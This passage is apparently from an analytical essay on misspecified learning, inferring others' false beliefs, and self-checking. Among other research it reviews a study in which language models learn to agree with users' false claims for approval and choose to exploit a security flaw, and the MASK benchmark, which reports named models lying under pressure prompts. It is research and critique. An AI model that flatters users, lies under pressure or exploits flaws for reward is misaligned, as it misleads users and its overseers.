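An assistant that always agrees wins approval 60 per cent of the time and learns that θ is 0.6, which fits its data perfectly. It concludes that telling the truth would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing, and its approval rate stays 20 percentage points lower than if it told the truth. An assistant that always tells the truth learns that θ is 0.2, which also fits its data perfectly, and keeps telling the truth. It falsely expects that agreeing would win approval 20 per cent of the time, when the actual rate is 60 per cent, but this error does not lower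 its approval rate.

To find the tipping point between the two, let π be the share of replies in which the assistant agrees. By its mirror-image assumption, approval of an agreeing reply and disapproval of a truthful one are equally good evidence that the user likes agreement. The best-fitting θ is therefore the share of all replies that end in one of these two ways:

θ = 0.6π + (1 − 0.8)(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.4π

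Agreeing looks better when θ is above 0.5, which happens when π is above 0.75. In general, if *s* and *h* are the true approval rates for agreement and truth, the threshold for π is (*h* − 0.5)/(*s* + *h* − 1).

Up to a point, the assistant can experiment without learning anything useful, whereas a few trials would have been enough for the courier on the ring road. If the assistant tells the truth in one reply out of ten, θ is 0.56, so agreeing still looks better, even though truthful replies win approval 80 per cent of the time. The assistant's model no longer fits its data, since it predicts 44 per cent approval for truth, but ordinary updating only compares hypotheses with each other and doesn't test whether any of them is adequate.

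The outcome depends on which approval rates are above one half:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of truth | Assistant with the mirror-image model | Assistant that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Keeps doing whichever it mostly does already | Does whichever wins more approval |
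| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches back and forth | Does whichever wins more approval |

As an example of switching, suppose the user approves of agreement 20 per cent of the time and of truth 40 per cent. An assistant that always agrees infers that θ is 0.2 and that telling the truth would win approval 80 per cent of the time. When it switches to truth, it wins approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it infers that θ is 0.6 and switches back to agreeing.

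Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists in this region, but this holds only for equilibria in which the assistant always does the same thing. The cycle also requires the assistant's beliefs to depend only on its recent behaviour. An assistant that learned from its whole history would drift towards agreeing in a quarter of its replies. At that share, θ is exactly 0.5, both replies look equally good to the assistant, and the mixture is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

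Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding truth more than agreement isn't enough to make such an assistant honest. Truth must be approved more than half the time, and agreement less than half. They get the same result for fabricated answers by replacing agreement with fluency and truth with accuracy. The calculation is sound, but the threshold of one half comes entirely from the mirror-image assumption, so it applies to a real system only to the extent that the assumption holds for that system.

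### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues then put six language models in the assistant's position: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each exchange, a simulated user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose "agree" or "correct". It then received a score of 0 or 1. The researchers instructed it to maximise the user's satisfaction and to look at what had actually earned a reward. Each model learned only from a record of its last ten exchanges, included in the prompt, without retraining.

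The study covered 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten trials of 50 exchanges for each. It measured how often the model switched and how often it agreed in the last ten exchanges of a trial. The results followed the pattern in the table. When truth usually won approval and agreement usually didn't, the median rate of agreement was near zero in all six models. With the rates reversed, the models agreed almost all the time. Results varied much more between trials when both rates were high, and switching was most common when both were low.

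The same pattern would appear without any mirror-image belief if the models simply repeated replies that won approval and changed those that didn't. They would switch constantly when both approval rates were low, seldom switch when both were high, and mostly agree when only agreement won approval. Xu and colleagues assumed that earlier training had taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, but they never measured what the models expected from the reply the models weren't giving.

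A better test would use a history for which the two accounts predict different replies. Suppose 24 of 32 agreeing replies won approval, as did all 8 truthful ones. The mirror-image model gives a θ of 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6, and favours agreeing. An assistant with a separate estimate for each kind of reply would tell the truth.

Xu and colleagues also claim their results rule out the standard equilibrium model, in which the assistant already knows both approval rates. That seems right but proves little, because the language models had to learn the rates from ten exchanges at a time.

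Their other experiment is about beliefs with a restricted range. The model could report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it wasn't caught and losing 100 if it was. Exploiting is better only if the risk of getting caught is below 45 per cent. In the theory, an agent that can't imagine a risk above 10 per cent will settle on 10 per cent however often it is caught. It will then expect exploiting to score 80 points on average, even where the true average is −100.

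The researchers ran 50 rounds at each of 11 levels of risk, again with ten trials each, and gave the models three different sets of instructions:

| Instructions | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The risk is below 10% | Exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught |
| The risk is above 90% | Almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk |
| Estimate the risk from experience, but keep the estimate between 10% and 60% | Exploited it less as the risk rose, but often went on doing so above 45% |

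Here the belief came from the prompt. The overconfident version included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures" and cast the model as a hacker. The belief's persistence is therefore mainly a sign that language models follow instructions, and it reveals little about whether training gives them beliefs that evidence can't change. Xu and colleagues recommend designing systems whose range of beliefs makes unsafe actions look bad, and the pessimistic instructions had that effect. But the models then acted on a false belief whenever the risk was low, and in other settings doing so would make them give up safe and useful actions for no reason.

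### When learning makes decisions worse

In the cases so far, experience only fails to correct an error. In 2018 Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack argued that it can also make an overconfident person's decisions steadily worse. She is certain that her ability is greater than it is, and she is also learning about something else that affects her results. When the results disappoint her, she blames this other factor and adjusts her behaviour accordingly. This makes her results worse, so she blames that factor more.

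For example, suppose a student's number of correct answers equals her ability plus her effort, and her professor gives one mark for each. Her ability is 10, but she is certain that it is 20. Effort *e* costs her the equivalent of *e*²/20 marks, so the effort that seems best to her is ten times the number of marks she thinks she gets per correct answer. Assume for simplicity that she estimates the marks per correct answer from her latest result alone.

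| Test | Marks she thinks she gets per correct answer | Effort | Marks expected | Marks received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Second | 0.67 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Third | 0.63 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| Eventually | 0.62 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

She puts in the right amount of effort before she learns anything. By the end, she puts in too little, is convinced that the professor ignores more than a third of her correct answers, and predicts her marks perfectly.

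Now suppose she is underconfident and certain that her ability is 5. Her first result is better than she expected, so she decides that the professor gives 1.33 marks per correct answer, and works harder. Her next result is lower than she now expects, so she lowers her estimate to 1.27, and it settles at about 1.28. Working harder has slightly reduced the error in her estimate, whereas the overconfident student's reaction made hers larger.

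*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) reports an experimental test of this theory. Overconfident participants put in less effort as they learned, and their beliefs about the marker's accuracy got worse, as the theory predicts. The experiment found no effect in underconfident participants, so only the prediction about overconfidence has clear support. Any effect in the underconfident group may have been too small to detect, since the theory describes their learning as self-correcting.

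A similar asymmetry appears when the false belief is about someone else. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, Echenique and Li (2025) describe a school and an employment market that hold a fixed, false belief about a student's ability. If they underestimate her, they take her good results to mean that her effort is unusually productive. The school then assesses her more closely, which makes her work harder and limits the mistake about her effort, so there is only one equilibrium. If they overestimate her, they take her disappointing results to mean that her effort achieves little. The school then assesses her less, which makes its view of her effort more pessimistic, and even a small error about ability can lead to a large error about effort.

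In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) study people who are wrong about their own motives. Their agent gives the future less weight than he thinks he does. He remembers what he did but not the passing reasons for it, so he infers them from his behaviour. A student who goes to too many parties because he is impatient concludes that parties must be great fun, and goes to even more. A smoker who keeps failing to cut down may decide that smoking helps him concentrate.

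A person who misjudges his own impatience often learns to predict his behaviour well in a stable situation, sometimes perfectly. Heidhues and colleagues show that he can do this without coming to understand his impatience, although economists have usually taken accurate predictions as evidence of that understanding. His error reappears when circumstances change. For example, a smoker may rightly expect to keep smoking through a stressful period at work, but wrongly expect to stop when it ends.

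The false self-view always leaves the agent worse off, by the standards he thinks he follows, when he decides how much to consume, but it can help when he decides when to work. Someone who keeps putting off work may conclude that he is usually very busy, so an average day seems like a good opportunity to get something done.

### Which wrong models survive competition

Economists disagree about when people with better models do better and when wrong models disappear, partly because they judge success in different ways. Some compare how well the models fit the data, others how much the people who use them actually gain, and others how much those people expect to gain.

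Comparing models by fit tends to eliminate wrong ones if the data don't depend on anyone's actions, because each observation then favours the true model on average, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. But data often do depend on actions. When the assistant always agrees, the mirror-image model and a correct model with a separate rate for each reply both predict 60 per cent approval, so their fit to these data can't show which is right. Cuimin Ba studies an agent who tests her model against a rival and switches if the rival does sufficiently better. Jin shows that such an agent settles on the model that needs fewer or less exact coincidences, which may not be the true one.

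A wrong model can earn its holder a higher real payoff than a correct one would if other people react to the holder. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) describes a society in which members of two groups with different models meet in pairs. A model is stable if its holders do at least as well on average as a small group of newcomers with another model.

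Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Two correctly informed firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If one firm is bound to produce 6, the other's best response is to produce 3, and the bound firm earns 18 while the other earns 9. A correctly informed firm would like to make such a commitment, but its rival knows the firm would change its mind. A false model constructed by He and Libgober has the effect of a commitment. Those who hold it think that results depend only on their own choices, a kind of illusion of control. Against correctly informed opponents, they end up making the choice that would be best to commit to.

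A firm with a fixed false belief could get the same advantage in one market, but the right commitment may differ from market to market. A firm with a flexible wrong model learns something about each market and adapts. He and Libgober give conditions under which only flexible wrong models can displace the correct one.

Success can also depend on how common a model is. If two firms both insisted on producing 6, for example, the price would be zero. He and Libgober show that a model can also do badly while it is rare and well once it is common. People who share a wrong model produce data for one another, and these data can lead them to more profitable beliefs than they would form among the correctly informed. In other games, people with the wrong model and the correctly informed coexist.

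These results assume that people can tell which group an opponent belongs to and respond accordingly. A bridge doesn't respond to the courier, so a false belief can't give her a better route than the best one available. But a wrong model can still lead to a better choice than a correct one. The courier's model is correct in the sense that it includes the truth, yet she is stuck on the ring road and loses 9 minutes a trip. A colleague who is certain that the bridge never closes has a model that excludes the truth, but he takes the faster route.

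Eilat and Eliaz (2024), in *Rational Misspecification*, ask when someone who suspects that her model is wrong can reasonably choose not to improve it. She can't calculate the expected benefit of a better model, because she doesn't know what it would tell her. But she can consider every model consistent with what she already knows and work out the most she could be losing. The courier on the ring road could be losing at most 15 minutes a trip, if the bridge were always open. If finding out would take more time than she could possibly save, she can reasonably keep her current model. Because this calculation gives only an upper limit on her loss, it can justify not investigating but can't show that investigating is worthwhile.

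Eilat and Eliaz apply the idea to a population with a wrong theory of what a costly action achieves. Some members already act as they would if they knew the true theory, but for the wrong reason. If consultants offer to reveal the true theory, then in equilibrium only these people hire them.

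## Inferring someone else's false belief from what they do and say

Someone who watches Sally walk to the empty basket cannot tell from that alone what she believes. She may think the marble is there. She may know it is in the box and want the basket, perhaps to carry something. She may know where the marble is and go the wrong way out of habit. Or she may have seen Anne move the marble and be pretending that she didn't. Telling her where the marble is would help her only in the first case.

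Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum give a similar example in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The obvious explanation is that he wanted a book and falsely believed the library opens on Sundays. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. This explanation would be more plausible if he turned up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

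### Inverse planning

Planning starts from beliefs and desires and ends with an action. *Inverse planning* starts from the action and works back to the beliefs and desires that would have led to it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people infer the mental states behind other people's actions. It works like this:

1. List the combinations of belief and desire that the agent might have, and give each a prior probability.
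2. For each combination, work out how good every available action would look to an agent who had it.
3. Turn these values into probabilities by assuming that the agent is roughly rational, so that she usually takes the action that looks best to her but sometimes takes a worse one.
4. When she acts, apply Bayesian updating to the combinations, with her action as the observation.
5. Work out what she would now believe after seeing the result, and repeat for her next action.

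The usual rule for step 3 makes the probability of an action proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is its expected utility by the agent's own beliefs and β measures how reliably she picks the best action. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. If β is 1 and one action's expected utility is 2 units higher than another's, she is about 7.4 times as likely to take it. So the worse a mistake an action would be under some hypothesis, the more it counts against that hypothesis.

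Two of the explanations for Sally's walk are that she wants the marble and thinks it is in the basket, or that she knows the marble is in the box and wants the basket itself. If the observer's prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the false belief, seeing the walk leaves them unchanged, because Sally would walk to the basket in both cases.

Then she reaches the basket, finds no marble, and starts searching the room. Suppose someone who wanted the marble would do this 90 per cent of the time, and someone who wanted the basket only 10 per cent of the time. The search is nine times as likely if she wanted the marble, so the odds that she had a false belief rise to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. If she hadn't searched, the odds would have fallen to 4 to 9.

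The search is informative because the empty basket changes Sally's belief but not her desire. While she is walking to the basket, an observer can't tell whether she has a false belief and one desire or a true belief and a different desire, since either would take her there. Once she sees that the basket is empty, what she does next depends on what she wanted, and from that the observer can work out what she must have believed when she set out.

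Her reaction is no help against pretence, though. Suppose the observer also considers that Sally knows where the marble is and wants Anne to think she doesn't:

| | Thinks the marble is in the basket | Wants the basket | Is pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds before and after the walk | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that she then searches | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Odds after the search | 36 | 1 | 0.9 |

A good pretender searches as a mistaken person would, so the odds between a mistake and pretence stay at 40 to 1, and pretence is now almost as likely as wanting the basket. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses inverse planning to model how viewers interpret animated characters, and anyone who wants to fool an observer can use the same reasoning to choose a convincing act. To detect whether Sally is pretending, the observer would need a situation in which pretending would make her lose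 something she wants, or one in which she thinks nobody is watching.

### The food-truck experiments

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's judgements match this kind of calculation. In their first experiment, participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, one of which may be empty. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot.

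In one scenario, he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably believed the Mexican truck was in the far spot. The inference seems natural, although the Mexican truck never appears. Walking takes effort, so he would not have passed the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better. He rejected the Lebanese truck, which leaves only the Mexican one.

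The model makes the same inference by adding the student's eyesight to inverse planning. The probability of an explanation, given what he did, is proportional to the product of four terms:

- how likely he was to act that way, given his desires and his updated belief
- how likely he was to reach that updated belief, given what he saw and what he believed before
- how likely he was to see what he saw, given where he was standing and where the trucks were
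- the prior probability of his earlier belief, his desires and the situation

Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot, and the researchers analysed 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 participants could not see where three food carts were. They knew which carts the character preferred, and that some might be closed, and had to work out from his path which cart was where. The researchers compared the full model with two simplified versions and with a formula that used only cues from the character's movement, such as whether he was heading towards a truck. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match:

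| | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Model in which he knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Model in which walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model with no room for false beliefs can't predict people's judgements about beliefs at all. The last row is more awkward for the full model, because simple movement cues predicted these judgements just as well. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue formula's predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the finer differences between scenarios. The formula also had ten weights to fit to the participants' answers. The other two columns, where movement cues did much worse, are better evidence that people reason jointly about beliefs and desires.

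The full model did worse on beliefs than on desires. In an earlier report from 2011, which seems to describe the same sixteen people, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggested that this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the movement shows what she wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The student was a shape on a screen, so there were no real beliefs to check the inferences against. The researchers also acknowledge that people may expect one another to be more rational than they are. If so, a model that matched their judgements would be wrong in the same way.

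The student's walk also doesn't show how confident he was. Suppose the Korean truck is worth 6 to him and walking behind the building to look subtracts 2 from whatever he gets. If *p* is his probability that the Mexican truck is there and *M* is what it is worth to him, looking is worthwhile when *p*(*M* − 6) is more than 2. If *M* is 10, he must think the truck is more likely than not to be there. If *M* is 26, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. So the same walk fits a student who likes the truck moderately and was fairly sure it was there, and one who loves it and knew it was unlikely to be there. The second student was uncertain and unlucky but had no false belief, like the Harold who expected to find the library closed.

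### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Inverse planning assumes that the agent plans reasonably well. The researchers left out five of the original 78 food-truck scenarios, leaving 73, because no combination of belief and desire could make the student's path rational. The 2011 report included such scenarios, and they accounted for most of the largest gaps between the model's judgments and the participants'. People evidently make judgments about someone who plans badly that the model doesn't capture.

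Dropping the assumption altogether makes the problem insoluble. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. All her false beliefs, biases and bad habits belong to the planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the agent wants.

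Sally's behaviour therefore has explanations like these:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To find the marble | Sensibly, from a false belief about where it is |
| To avoid finding the marble | As badly as possible, from the same false belief |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She doesn't; she just goes to the basket and then searches |

Watching her for longer would not rule any of them out, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. This is a more serious problem than the one with the student's walk, where further observations could help. For example, if he crossed the campus for the Mexican truck on days when it hardly ever came, he would have to like it a great deal.

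An observer cannot rule out the last three explanations, silly as they are, by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program specifies what Sally does, it needs only a few more instructions to add "and that is what she wants" or "and she wants nothing". Reversing both her desires and her planning, as in the second row, also adds very little. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly which mistakes she makes and how large they are. That it is longer is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, and the whole comparison assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. But even if the sensible explanation were as short as the others, simplicity would not favour it.

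Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible planning. They call these *normative assumptions*. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about who has made a mistake. A helper without them might conclude that Sally was avoiding the marble, and try to help by hiding it better.

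### Assumptions and observations that help

The simplest remedy is to know the goal in advance. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people searching a home, does this by asking what a person believes, assuming she has a particular goal. If she is looking for an object and is about to open a cupboard that doesn't contain it, she probably has a false belief about the cupboard. If she has walked past the container that holds it and doesn't go back, she probably doesn't think it is there. Neither action would show much about her beliefs if her goal were unknown.

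In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use known goals to learn about more lasting false beliefs, those about how actions affect the world. Someone steering a spacecraft in a video game may underestimate its inertia and keep overshooting the landing site. An observer who assumes that she understands the controls has to conclude that she wants to land in the wrong place or is very clumsy. Reddy and colleagues instead assume that her actions would be nearly the best ones if the controls worked as she thinks they do. They first observe her on tasks with known goals and find the beliefs that make her actions most likely. They then use those beliefs to infer her goal when it is unknown.

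An observer can't work out what a pilot believes about the controls from flights towards only one known goal. If she always flies towards the same landing site, her actions fit the absurd belief that every button takes her straight there. Several goals rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all her flights. They also help to distinguish a false belief from an odd desire. A pilot who underestimates inertia overshoots, landing too far right when she comes from the left and too far left when she comes from the right, whereas one who wanted to land to the right of the site would do so from both directions.

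Reddy and colleagues also found it useful to assume that a person's beliefs are not too far from the truth. One version of their method allows her to be wrong about which button does what, but not to expect a result that no button could produce. In simulations, a standard method that assumed the agent's beliefs were correct learned the wrong goals from her mistakes. It learned accurate goals once it had an estimate of her beliefs. In a study of 12 people playing the landing game, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. A computer could then assist the players by working out where each was trying to go and steering there. In principle, their method can also learn beliefs when the goals are unknown, but they found that this usually made the problem too difficult.

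In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) try to infer desires, false beliefs and weakness of will together. In one of their examples, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café. Perhaps she was avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knew it would tempt her, or perhaps she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Their model doesn't determine which explanation is right from one walk, but it shows how the parts of each explanation depend on each other. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, she must like it a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes it.

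A second walk would probably settle the matter, because someone who has found the noodle shop closed has no reason to go that way again the next day, but someone who is avoiding doughnuts does. Evans and colleagues also use repeated choices to separate preference from temptation. In one case the agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Their model still gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, because the pattern of her choices suggested that she gave in when she passed close to the doughnuts. When they used a model that treated all her lapses as random error, they inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The effects of a false belief can also be mistaken for a preference. The courier takes the ring road every day because she wrongly thinks that the bridge is often closed, not because she prefers long trips.

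More observations don't always help, even if the observer makes reasonable assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents whose preferences between rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer, as people's often do. They show that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about her preferences to determine the best course of action for her. The observer also has to allow for learning. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's idea of the controls stays the same, but the people who most need help are often beginners, whose false beliefs change from day to day. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer watching someone gradually learn to act well. They prove that the observer can infer what the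 person wants for some kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible for others.

In most of this work, a researcher decides beforehand which beliefs and goals the observer should consider. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that makes this choice automatically. The system proposes a model of the agent, revises it if necessary, and then does the inverse planning. This saves researchers work, but the explanation the system finds still depends on the assumption that the agent is roughly rational.

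### Mistaken speakers and deceptive ones

People can say what they believe, which should make the observer's task easier, but a false statement may come from a false belief or from an intention to mislead.

In 1997 Mark Lee and Yorick Wilks proposed a rule for telling the two apart. They designed it for ViewGen, a program that interprets dialogue by tracking what each person believes, including what each believes about the others. Suppose Anne tells John that the marble is in the basket. By default the program, in John's position, assumes that Anne believes this and wants John to believe it. It drops either assumption if it already has evidence against it.

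Now suppose John is sure that the marble is in the box. What he should conclude depends on what he already thought Anne believed:

| What John thought before Anne spoke | What he should conclude |
|---|---|
| Anne believes the marble is in the basket | She is mistaken |
| Anne believes the marble is in the box | She is trying to deceive him |
| Anne believes the marble is in the box, and knows that he knows she does | She doesn't mean it literally and may be joking |
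| He had no idea what Anne believed | He can't tell |

In the second row, John's evidence blocks the assumption that Anne believes what she says, but not the assumption that she wants him to believe it. Together these amount to deception. In the third row, Anne can't expect the deception to work, so John should look for another meaning. Lee and Wilks were mainly interested in this case because they wanted the program to recognise irony.

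The rule is sound as far as it goes, but the hardest part is finding out what Anne believed before she spoke. Lee and Wilks concede that hearers often have no view about that. If John saw Anne watching when the marble went into the box, he has good evidence of her belief. Otherwise he may have to infer it from her behaviour, which is difficult. Lee and Wilks also admit that their definition of deception is too strict for all but the simplest cases, since a skilled liar may begin setting up the lie several sentences earlier. The rule also compares Anne's statement with what John believes, not with the facts. If someone has moved the marble back to the basket and only Anne saw it, John will think she is mistaken or lying when she is telling the truth.

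### Lies and honest errors in language models

A tester can ask a language model the same question many times under different conditions, which is seldom possible with a person. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to separate *accuracy*, whether a model's beliefs are true, from *honesty*, whether its statements match its beliefs. Many earlier tests didn't separate them. A test that only counts false statements can't distinguish a model that lies from one that doesn't know, and it makes a more knowledgeable model seem more honest than it is.

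The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4). The model first gets a *pressure prompt*, a realistic task that gives it an incentive to say something false, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure. The testers then ask about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief on the matter and the testers don't count its statement as a lie. Another language model reads each reply and extracts the answer, and a program compares them:

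| Neutral answer (belief) | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate and honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate, but lying |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate, but honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate and lying, although the statement is true |

The third row covers the honest false belief. The pressure prompts avoid claims such as "new evidence suggests" because these might change what the model believes, and a false statement would then be a mistake instead of a lie.

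Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Ten well-known ones lied on between 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 45 per cent. None of the leading models was plainly honest more than 46 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27 per cent of cases, which the benchmark's honesty score doesn't penalise. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These figures date from March 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the method is now of more interest than the ranking.

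The method also makes mistakes. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86 per cent of them. Their definition of lying requires that the model intend to mislead someone, but they don't check for that intent. They rely instead on having written situations in which a false statement would plausibly deceive someone.

A more basic objection is that a language model's answer to a neutral question may not be a belief at all. Ren and colleagues accept that this is controversial. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it when not pressured to lie and its answers to related questions agree. In support, they point out that larger models pass these consistency checks more often. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it whether it had been honest, using a prompt meant to release it from the role it had been playing. Excluding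 evasive replies, its answers matched the benchmark's classifications 84 per cent of the time.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because a model could report a lie simply by comparing its earlier statement with the answer it would give now, as the benchmark does. Consistency is better evidence, especially on the indirect questions, but a neutral question can also influence the answer. A model may have learned to repeat a popular misconception, or an approved answer, whenever someone asks about a topic directly. In one of the six kinds of scenario, the testers don't ask for the model's belief. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the instructions in those examples supply the facts privately and encourage a false account of them, so the testers assume that the model believes the supplied facts. John makes the same assumption about Anne when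 he has seen her watching.

Defining a model's belief as its neutral answer is good enough for many purposes. If a model gives the right figure when it has no reason to do otherwise and the wrong one when its instructions favour it, teaching it more facts won't solve the problem, whether or not the neutral answer counts as a belief. The definition fails when a model gives the same false answer under all conditions. The benchmark then classifies the model as honestly mistaken, even if it is also lying when asked neutrally. Only other evidence, such as the model's internal workings, could distinguish the lie from a mistake.

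## Checking one's own beliefs for error

Anne can say of Sally, "The marble is in the box, but she believes it is in the basket." Sally can't believe the same thing about herself. If Anne's evidence persuaded Sally, she would stop believing that the marble is in the basket, so Anne's sentence would no longer be true.

In 1942, G. E. Moore discussed the sentence "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". A common variant is "It is raining and I do not believe it". Such sentences sound absurd although they are consistent and may well be true, a puzzle now called *Moore's paradox*. Other people could say the same thing about Moore without absurdity, and he could say it about his past self.

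The logic of belief explains part of the absurdity. Someone who believed the whole sentence would believe both that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is raining. By axiom 4, anyone who believes that it is raining also believes that she believes it. She would then have contradictory beliefs about her own mind, which axiom D rules out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls such claims *blindspots*, meaning that they are consistent but a particular person can't rationally believe them at a particular time. Any claim that a person is now making a specific mistake is a blindspot for that person. So Sally can't find her errors by picking out her false beliefs, because each of her beliefs looks true to her.

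### The preface paradox

A person can still rationally believe that she is wrong about *something*. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found mistakes in his earlier books. Both attitudes seem sensible, yet his beliefs can't all be true. Makinson's real example was R. L. Wilder's mathematics textbook. Its 1952 preface mentions "errors and shortcomings", and a 1982 reprint had three pages of corrections.

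Makinson tentatively replies that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some of his beliefs to make the set rational, though he has no particular reason to drop any one of them.

Henry Kyburg had already rejected the principle that causes the problem, that someone who rationally believes two things may rationally believe both together. His example was a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. If a 99 per cent chance is enough for belief, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win. Kyburg accepted this but denied that she should combine these beliefs into one. The author can likewise hold each belief without combining them.

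One problem with allowing incompatible beliefs is that philosophers usually treat a clash between plausible claims as proof that one of them must be given up, and it isn't clear why they should if incompatible beliefs are fine. Kyburg could answer that a clash among three claims is worth pursuing, while one spread over a whole book gives little idea of where to look. But his approach doesn't always prevent belief in a contradiction. Suppose a logic student has to pick 100 logical truths from a list that also contains contradictions. He believes each of his answers but also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, he believes a contradiction. If none is, his belief that one is wrong is itself a contradiction, because it denies something that logic guarantees.

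A third reply replaces outright belief with probability. If a book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99 per cent sure of each, she should expect about three errors, and the chance that there are none is about 5 per cent. These probabilities are consistent. This reply seems the most useful for checking because it gives a rough idea of how many errors there are to find, though it doesn't settle what the author believes outright. Finding the errors takes evidence that would look different if a particular belief were false. The methods below for getting such evidence are in rough order of effort, starting with the easiest.

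### Writing down a prediction

Before setting out, the courier can write down "bridge open, 95 per cent". This takes a few seconds and gives her a record that hindsight can't alter. If the belief is wrong, the results will eventually contradict what she wrote.

A written prediction also makes it harder to explain the results away. Saul Kripke described an argument that would let someone dismiss any unwelcome evidence. If I know that my car is in the car park, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, so I can ignore a colleague who says he saw a car just like it being towed. Gilbert Harman replied that getting the evidence can change what I know. I may have known this morning where the car was, but I may no longer know it after hearing my colleague's report.

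A failed prediction doesn't show which belief was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose prospective employer doesn't turn up for lunch. His watch may be slow, he may have the wrong restaurant, or she may have forgotten. A single failure may also be bad luck, since the courier expects a closed bridge one day in twenty. A vague prediction, such as "there may be delays", can hardly fail.

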